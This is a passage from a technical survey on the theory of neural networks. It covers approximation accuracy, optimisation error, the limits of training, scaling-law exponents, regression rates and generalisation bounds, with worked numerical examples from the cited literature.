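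- It requires activations with a continuous derivative, which excludes ReLU. Malach and colleagues expect the result to extend to ReLU but did not prove it.
- It treats the number of inputs as fixed, and the targets that satisfy its assumptions are extremely steep.

Shallow networks also seem able to weakly approximate the functions that Eldan and Shamir used to separate one hidden layer from two, so the theorem doesn't apply to those functions. Malach and colleagues left open whether deeper networks can learn them to high accuracy.

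A second result covers targets with many inputs and algorithms that see only averages over the data, each with a small error. Most learning algorithms have versions that work this way. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of targets, at least weakly, if and only if weighted sums of some fixed, polynomially long list of functions weakly approximate every target in the class. Parity functions, which indicate whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones, do not meet this condition, so no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn them. Yet a network with one hidden layer of modest size can represent any of them.

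### Designing a network so that training succeeds

In apparent contrast, Welper (2020) proved in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* that if an algorithm can compute good weights for a network from the training data, the network can be extended so that gradient descent finds the same weights.

The extension adds fewer than 12 layers, and some of its weights represent the state of a computer running the algorithm. Welper designed the loss so that the direction of steepest descent at each state leads to the next state, so each step of gradient descent carries out one step of the algorithm. When the algorithm halts, one more step switches the output to that of the original network, which now has the weights the algorithm computed.

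Welper's result doesn't contradict the theorem of Malach and colleagues, because that theorem assumes an ordinary starting point, while Welper designs both the extension and its initial weights. Welper notes that the method is not practical. Building the extension requires an algorithm that already finds good weights, and running that algorithm directly would be easier.

Welper's smaller extension also needs a loss that sometimes rises during training. If the loss must never rise, the construction's added layers become wide enough to list every possible state of the computer's memory. For an algorithm that uses two tapes of 100 binary symbols, the bound on the layers' width exceeds 10⁶⁴.

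### How accurate are trained networks on smooth functions?

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, compared trained ReLU networks with compressed sensing, which approximates a function by a weighted sum of polynomials, here chosen from about 3,000, and favours sums in which few coefficients are large. Both methods used the target function's values at up to about 1,000 random points. Adcock and Dexter repeated each test with 20 sets of points and trained the networks with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

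One target was the analytic function

exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64).

No network got beyond three correct digits. Compressed sensing reached nearly eight, so the data were sufficient for high accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours compressed sensing, because Adcock and Dexter set its error tolerance using the target's true coefficients, which are normally unknown.

Networks did better on a less smooth function of eight inputs, where their best error was about a fifth of compressed sensing's. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane, they never got more than two digits correct. The two-neuron ramp described earlier can approximate such a jump, but a root-mean-square error of 0.001 requires a weight of about a million. The trained networks' weights started small and never grew large enough.

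Adcock and Dexter also proved that, for analytic functions, some architecture and training procedure match the accuracy of compressed sensing with the same number of samples. The network approximates the polynomials that compressed sensing uses, so the method is no better than compressed sensing and also does poorly on functions with jumps.

Some of the networks fitted their training points almost exactly but had spikes between them. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) proved that a limited number of samples can by itself keep networks from reaching the accuracy that approximation theory allows. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extended this result to operators.

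### How close can training get to machine precision?

Michaud and colleagues compared ReLU networks with linear interpolation between the data points, using the same data and number of parameters for both. Interpolation was more accurate for functions of one or two inputs. With one input, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent the interpolation exactly, so the networks' extra error came entirely from training.

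The optimisation error was even clearer for the function x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. One hidden layer of 12 neurons with a smooth activation, four for each product, is enough to approximate it. Like the two-neuron formula for x³, this network needs extreme weights in exactly the right proportion. Rounding keeps its error from falling below about 10⁻⁸, but training with Adam stopped at an error of about 10⁻².

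To find out why, Michaud and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in different directions around a trained network's weights. They found that the loss rises steeply in a few directions and hardly changes in most others, like a long, narrow canyon. The gradient points mostly towards the steep walls, so Adam bounces between them instead of moving along the floor.

BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates curvature, reduced the error for polynomials in one variable to 10⁻⁷. Michaud and colleagues then trained a second network on the remaining error, scaled up to normal size, and added its output, scaled back down, to the first network's. This reduced the error on similar one-input problems to about 10⁻¹⁴, close to the double-precision limit of about 10⁻¹⁶. In some cases the error was eight orders of magnitude smaller than with well-tuned Adam. On the six-input function above, the same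 methods only reduced the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. BFGS is also impractical for large networks, because it works with a matrix of W² entries.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proved that Adam and stochastic gradient descent fail to converge to the lowest possible loss when training deep networks. This leaves open how close they come to that minimum, though in ordinary applications Adam often fits the training data very accurately.

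### Do errors shrink at the predicted rate?

When data are plentiful, the loss of a trained network often falls like W^(−α) over several orders of magnitude in the number of weights W. The standard approximation rate for functions with two derivatives gives a squared error of order W^(−4/d), which suggests a value for α. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that α is about 4/d for both mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. In this proposal, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the number of inputs, as for the low-dimensional surfaces discussed earlier.

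This prediction matches the best rate under continuous weight selection, while bit extraction would double the exponent to 8/d. Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, which let them vary the dimension and measure it separately from α. The results agreed with the theory. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

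Networks can do better than 4/d if the target has additional structure. On formulas from physics with more than two inputs, Michaud and colleagues found that the error of ReLU networks at first fell roughly as fast as it does with two inputs. Such formulas usually combine two numbers at a time, like the compositional targets discussed earlier. Networks with the formula's structure built in were only slightly more accurate, which suggests that ordinary networks had learned much of that structure. As the networks grew, optimisation error slowed the improvement.

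*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) studies networks that replace computationally intensive calculations of particle interactions. The intrinsic dimension is known here because it equals the interaction's number of degrees of freedom. The paper predicts that exponents derived from this dimension will be too low, since networks can capture some of the target's curvature around each data point.

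For language models the dimension is not known independently, and different assumptions give very different values. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses α = 2/d instead of 4/d and applies it to two well-known measurements:

| Measurement | α | d if α = 2/d | d if α = 4/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 26.3 | 52.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | about 0.35 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

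The paper attributes the lower exponent to large models that Kaplan and colleagues trained on too little data. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) adds that if part of the loss, p, never goes away, an exponent of about 1/3 describes the curve only up to a size of ((1 − p)/p)³. This is about 970,000 for p = 0.01 but only 729 for p = 0.1. Beyond that size, the curve flattens and the apparent exponent becomes much smaller.

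Estimates of the dimension can also be meaningless. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studied addition modulo a whole number, as on a clock face, where the data do not lie on a smooth surface. Standard methods still gave a plausible intrinsic dimension once the data were slightly perturbed. The measured exponent looked stable at any one problem size but changed by as much as half between sizes, which the theory doesn't explain.

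### What else could produce a power law?

Yasaman Bahri and colleagues distinguished two kinds of scaling with model size or data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Scaling is resolution-limited when the quantity being increased is the bottleneck, and the exponent then depends on the data and can reflect their dimension. It is variance-limited when the other quantity is the bottleneck. The loss then approaches a fixed limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks like 1/N or 1/D, where N is the width and D the amount of data. In wide networks, the 1/N term comes from random variation between initial weights, which averages out as the width grows, so an exponent of 1 in this case is not evidence about the target.

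Resolution-limited power laws don't require the geometry of a surface either. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) analyses linear models that also produce them. For example, suppose the k-th most important component of a target adds k^(−(1+a)) to the squared error when omitted. A model that captures the first W components then has a squared error of order W^(−a), and a need not be related to any dimension. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories carry over to large language models.

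Training alone can also produce a smooth error curve. In Michaud and colleagues' six-input example, the architecture error drops to almost zero at 12 neurons, but the error of the trained networks kept falling gradually well beyond that size. A measured exponent therefore cannot be treated as an approximation rate unless the optimisation error is known to be small.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

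In 2022, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that for some problems, accurate and stable networks exist but no algorithm can compute them from training data, so a better optimiser would not help. A network is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Their examples involve reconstructing a signal, such as a medical image, from a limited number of measurements.

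A small example shows how this can happen. Given a measurement y, we want the numbers u₁ and u₂ with u₁ + a·u₂ = y that minimise |u₁| + |u₂|. The answer is (y, 0) if a is between 0 and 1, and (0, y/a) if a is greater than 1. In both cases a tiny ReLU network computes the answer exactly and stably.

Suppose an algorithm has to construct this network and can read as many digits of a as it asks for, but only finitely many. If a is exactly 1, the algorithm must stop reading at some point and output a network. It would output the same network for some values of a slightly above and slightly below 1, because they agree with 1 to the precision it has read. At y = 1, the correct answer is close to (0, 1) for the values above and equal to (1, 0) for the values below, so the network is wrong by about ½ or more in at least one case. This happens however many digits the algorithm reads and however fast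 the computer is.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved that the accuracy achievable by training can have a sharp limit. For any whole numbers K > 2 and M, there are problems for which accurate and stable networks exist, but no training algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute such a network to K correct digits with probability above ½. An algorithm can achieve K − 1 digits, but only with arbitrarily large amounts of training data. M training samples are enough for K − 2 digits. Under additional conditions, they also gave an algorithm that computes stable networks for image reconstruction whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers.

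*The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021) studies similar barriers in estimation and computer-assisted proofs. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. Networks that are both accurate and stable exist for these problems, but their architecture may need to adapt to the problem.

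## What do the bounds say about generalisation from data?

Approximation theorems assume that we know the target f everywhere. In regression we know only n pairs (X, Y), where each Y is f(X) plus random noise. Least-squares regression chooses the network g that minimises the average of (g(X) − Y)² over these pairs. What matters in the end is the mean of (g(X) − f(X))² at a new random input X. Three errors contribute to it:

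- *Approximation error.* Even the best network in the class differs from f.
- *Estimation error.* The data are finite and noisy, so the network that fits them best is not the one closest to f.
- *Optimisation error.* Training may stop at a network that fits the data less well than the best one.

The size bounds control only the first. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved an inequality that contains all three. It covers ReLU networks with L hidden layers, bounded outputs and at most W nonzero weights, none larger than 1 in size. Up to constant factors, the mean squared error on new data is at most

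A² + Δ + W·(L·ln W + ln n)/n,

where A is the approximation error in the maximum norm and Δ is the average amount by which the training error exceeds its minimum over the class. The error is also at least of order Δ, minus a term like the last one. A good architecture therefore cannot make up for poor optimisation.

### Balancing approximation and estimation

Linear regression shows where the factor W/n comes from. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of W fixed functions and the noise has variance σ². The noise in the n observations forms a vector with expected squared length nσ². The model's possible predictions at the n data points form a W-dimensional space, and least squares fits the projection of the noise onto this space. This projection has expected squared length Wσ², which is σ²W/n per observation.

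For targets of smoothness s, the standard networks have a squared approximation error of order W^(−2s/d). Adding weights reduces this error but increases W/n. The sum is smallest, up to a constant, when the two are equal:

W^(−2s/d) = W/n, so W = n^(d/(2s+d)).

The squared error is then of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a faster rate for the whole class.

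The table shows the balance for the earlier example of four inputs and two derivatives, with 10⁸ samples and all constants set to 1.

| Weights W | Squared approximation error | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻² |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 2·10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | about 10⁻² |

A network with a million weights can approximate the target much more closely than one with 10,000, but once fitted to the data, it is no more accurate than one with 100. In general, a root-mean-square error of ε requires on the order of ε^(−d/s) weights and ε^(−2−d/s) samples. That is on the order of ε^(−2) samples per weight, or 10,000 when ε = 0.01.

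### Fewer weights do not mean fewer data

Very deep networks that use bit extraction have a squared approximation error of order W^(−4s/d). If their estimation error were still W/n, balancing the two errors would give a rate of n^(−4s/(4s+d)). In the example this is n^(−2/3), which is impossible because it is faster than Stone's limit of n^(−1/2).

The estimation error is larger because it depends on how many different patterns the network can fit. Yang measures this with the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued outputs. For width N and depth L it is at most of order (NL)², up to a logarithm, so the balance becomes

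(NL)^(−4s/d) = (NL)²/n.

This is the classical equation with (NL)² in place of W, and it gives the same rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Yang proved this rate up to a factor of (ln n)⁴ for every sufficiently large width and depth with NL of order n^(d/(4s+2d)). With 10⁸ samples in the example, NL is about 100. At constant width, the network then has on the order of 100 weights instead of 10,000, but each weight holds about 100 digits, and the data must determine all of those digits.

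Schmidt-Hieber used the same contradiction to prove a lower bound on network size without using VC dimension. If sparse networks with weights of at most 1 in absolute value could approximate the class with too few nonzero weights, the error of regression with them would shrink faster with sample size than is possible for any method. Reaching accuracy ε therefore requires at least on the order of ε^(−d/s)/(L·ln(1/ε)) nonzero weights.

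The logarithms matter in practice. At n = 10⁸, (ln n)⁴ is about 115,000, so with the other constants set to 1, a guarantee of n^(−1/2)·(ln n)⁴ is larger than 10. It falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 2·10¹¹. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) removed the logarithms for Lipschitz targets and very deep, fully connected networks.

### Regression with composed and analytic targets

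Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem covers targets composed of functions of a few variables. If each of these functions is Lipschitz and has at most t inputs, the squared error falls like n^(−2/(2+t)), up to logarithms, regardless of how many inputs the whole target has. The earlier binary tree with 128 inputs has t = 2, so its rate is n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/65) for general Lipschitz functions of 128 inputs. At n = 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give squared errors of 10⁻⁴ and 0.75.

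If the functions have different smoothness, the component with the slowest rate determines the overall rate. A rough function also lowers the effective smoothness of the functions applied before it. A component's effective smoothness is its own smoothness multiplied by that of every later function, with any later value above 1 counted as 1. If all seven levels of the tree have Hölder smoothness ½, the effective smoothness at the bottom is 1/128, and the rate drops to n^(−1/129). Schmidt-Hieber proved that no method can beat these rates, provided that no function in the composition has more inputs than the target or any earlier level.

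Some classical methods do much worse than networks. When the target is h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown Lipschitz function of one variable, the network's squared error falls like n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. Schmidt-Hieber showed that the error of estimators built from wavelets, which are localised waves at different scales, falls no faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). With ten inputs and a million samples, the wavelet rate is 0.1 and the network rate is 10⁻⁴.

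The theorem requires sparse networks, with about √n·ln n nonzero weights in the tree example. It fixes the number of nonzero weights but not their positions, so least squares would have to search over all possible positions. Yang points out that Taiji Suzuki's 2019 theorem, which gives optimal rates for Sobolev and Besov classes up to logarithms, has the same drawback. Kohler and Langer removed it by proving the rates for composed functions with fully connected networks, which can be either wide with a depth of order ln n or very deep with constant width. Their bound has an extra factor of (ln n)⁶. Since the right network size depends on the unknown smoothness, they suggest fitting networks of several sizes to one part of the data and using the rest to choose among them.

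All these rates assume that training finds a network whose fit to the data is close to the best possible. Schmidt-Hieber measures the shortfall by Δ, the expected gap between the trained network's empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk in the network class. The optimal rate holds, up to logarithmic factors, exactly when Δ is no larger than that rate. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent makes Δ this small.

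For analytic targets, Lai and colleagues proved in July 2026 that the squared error can fall almost like 1/n. With constant width and a depth of order (ln n)^(d+3), it is at most of order

(ln n)^(2d+9)·ln ln n/n.

The best possible rate for any method is (ln n)^d/n. This rate reflects the roughly (ln n)^d coefficients of the approximating polynomial, each of which adds an estimation error of order 1/n. For two inputs and a million samples, this rate is about 0.0002. The bound for networks is close to this rate only in its power of n. With constants set to 1, the network bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10²³.

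### Small networks that take many samples to find

The regression theorems bound the average error. Making the maximum error small can take far more data, even if a tiny network represents the function exactly and the data contain no noise.

Consider a function of ten inputs that is zero except for a small bump around a point y:

σ(1 − 20·(|x₁ − y₁| + … + |x₁₀ − y₁₀|)).

Twenty neurons in the first hidden layer compute the absolute values, and one neuron in the second computes the bump. The network has 62 nonzero weights and biases, none larger than 20. The bump has height 1 and fits into a cube of side 1/10, and the unit cube contains 10¹⁰ such cells. With fewer than 10¹⁰ samples, at least one cell contains no sample. If all the observed values are zero, the target could be a bump in that cell, the same bump upside down, or the zero function. Whatever function the algorithm returns, its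 maximum error is at least 1 for one of the two bumps. This error would add very little to the mean squared error, because the bump occupies less than 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, turned this into a general limit. They considered all functions that networks with W nonzero weights can approximate with a maximum error of at most W^(−α), for every W. If the networks may have at least two hidden layers, no algorithm can guarantee a maximum error that falls faster than n^(−1/d) with n samples, even when α is large and the functions are very easy to approximate. An accuracy of ε therefore takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples. If the depth may grow without limit, no algorithm can guarantee an error that falls as any positive power of 1/n. Limiting the squared size of the weights, as weight decay does, doesn't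 remove the obstacle.

By contrast, learning a function that polynomials approximate well takes only about as many samples as the polynomial has coefficients. A low-degree polynomial cannot change abruptly enough to form the narrow bumps that a network with few weights can place anywhere.

For the root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender found a milder limit. They showed that when α is large, some algorithm achieves an error of nearly n^(−1/2), although it may take impractically long to run, and that no algorithm can beat n^(−3/2). *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* tightened the limit to n^(−1/2−1/d) by placing a single bump at random. With 100 input variables, the error can fall no faster than n^(−0.51), which is barely faster than n^(−1/2), even if the approximation error falls like W^(−1000).

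These limits describe the error only as n grows. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, obtained explicit numbers. Suppose that the target can be any ReLU network with d inputs, L hidden layers of width at most 3d, and weights of size at most c. Guaranteeing a maximum error of 1/1024 then takes at least

2^d·c^(d(L+1))·(3d)^(d(L−1))

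samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and six hidden layers, the number is about 10¹⁶⁰, although such a network has at most 11,116 weights. The bound holds even if the algorithm chooses each sample point after seeing the earlier values, or makes random choices.

The required number of samples is so large because the class includes networks whose slope can grow exponentially with depth. Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound of the form (C/ε)^d, where C depends on the steepest slope in the class, using an algorithm that samples the target on a fine grid. Smaller weights reduce C, but the number of samples still grows like ε^(−d) as ε shrinks.

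Both theorems concern the worst target in the class. To test ordinary training, Berner and colleagues generated networks with random weights and trained other networks to imitate them from samples. In the hardest case they found with 100 samples, the maximum error of the best-trained network was 0.0027, about seven times the root-mean-square error. That target had narrow spikes that fell between the samples. Berner and colleagues left open whether most targets in the class are as hard as the worst ones. More knowledge about the target can help, as in Adcock and Dexter's polynomial-based procedure for analytic functions.

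### More weights than data

The classical balance requires far fewer weights than samples, but many successful networks have more weights than samples. Schmidt-Hieber cites AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. The sparse theorem allows any number of weights in total, because only the nonzero ones count, but ordinary training usually leaves most weights nonzero.

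In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that counting weights cannot explain this success. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without explicit regularisation, it learned every training label and classified about 86% of new images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same architecture again learned every label but classified only 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing.

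A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of samples has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large. It is therefore too loose to explain why the gap is only about 14 points when the network is trained on the true labels.

Memorising data takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any values at n distinct points in d dimensions. The network projects the inputs onto a line on which they remain distinct, then interpolates along it, as in the simplest construction at the start of this report. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 weights are enough.

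### Limiting the size of the weights

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. Let K again be the limit on how much the layers together can magnify a signal. As described earlier, the best match between such a network's output and n random signs is at most of order K·√(L/n), whatever the width. By a standard theorem, the gap between training and test loss is then at most of the same order, plus a term of order 1/√n. If K stays fixed, the gap therefore tends to zero as n grows, even if the network has many more weights than samples.

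Unlike the number of weights, K can differ between a network trained on true labels and the same network trained on random ones. A network that outputs n random signs exactly has an average match of 1, so its K must be at least of order √(n/L), which is about 70 for 50,000 samples and ten layers. In 2017, Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky measured a related quantity in trained networks and found that it was larger after training on random labels.

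The same approach can produce the optimal regression rate. The earlier lower bound for norm-constrained networks allows a squared approximation error of order K^(−4s/(d−2s)) at constant depth, if d > 2s. If networks achieve this, balancing it against K/√n gives

K = n^((d−2s)/(2(d+2s))),

and the squared error is n^(−2s/(d+2s)), with no limit on the width. Yunfei Yang and Ding-Xuan Zhou proved in a paper published in 2025 that norm-constrained networks with more weights than data can indeed achieve nearly optimal rates.

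For deep networks in practice, the bounds are usually too large to be informative. If each of ten layers can magnify a signal threefold, K is 59,049, and K·√(L/n) is about 835 for 50,000 samples. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found in 2019 that several such bounds increased with the amount of training data, because the norms grew, even though the test error fell. They also constructed examples in which a network generalises well, but no bound that holds uniformly over the networks that training might produce can show that it does.

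### When fitting the noise does little harm

A network that fits noisy data exactly also fits all the noise, which is harmful when there is one input variable. If the network joins n noisy observations by straight lines, the noise contributes a variance of ((1−λ)² + λ²)σ² at a fraction λ of the way between two neighbouring points. The average over λ is 2σ²/3, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

With many inputs, the noise can spread over so many directions that it hardly affects new predictions. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler called this benign overfitting, and in 2020 they determined when it occurs in linear regression. For example, suppose the output depends on one input of variance 1, and there are also D irrelevant inputs, each of variance 1/D. If D is much larger than n, many weighted sums of the inputs fit the data exactly. We choose the one with the smallest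 sum of squared weights.

The irrelevant inputs then absorb almost all the noise. Since each has a tiny variance, this noise adds only about σ²n/D to the squared error on new data. Estimating the weight of the relevant input adds about σ²/n. With 1,000 samples and a million irrelevant inputs, the total is about 0.002σ², although the model fits every noisy observation exactly. With only 2,000 irrelevant inputs, the squared error would be comparable to the noise variance.

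Similar results exist for some neural networks. In 2023, Guy Kornowski, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on a classification problem where some labels were wrong. Under various assumptions, fitting all the labels made predictions on new data moderately worse with one input variable and barely worse with many.

Benign overfitting therefore depends on the data and on which of the many exact fits training selects. Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak proved that deep networks with more weights than data can reach the minimum training error by gradient descent and still miss the optimal regression rate for smooth targets. They later analysed gradient descent with settings chosen to prevent this. For Hölder targets with an exponent between ½ and 1, the squared error falls almost like n^(−1/(d+1)). This rate is optimal for exponent ½, but slower than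 the optimal n^(−2/(d+2)) for Lipschitz targets, which have exponent 1. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) studies over-parameterised networks trained by gradient descent when the observations are not independent.
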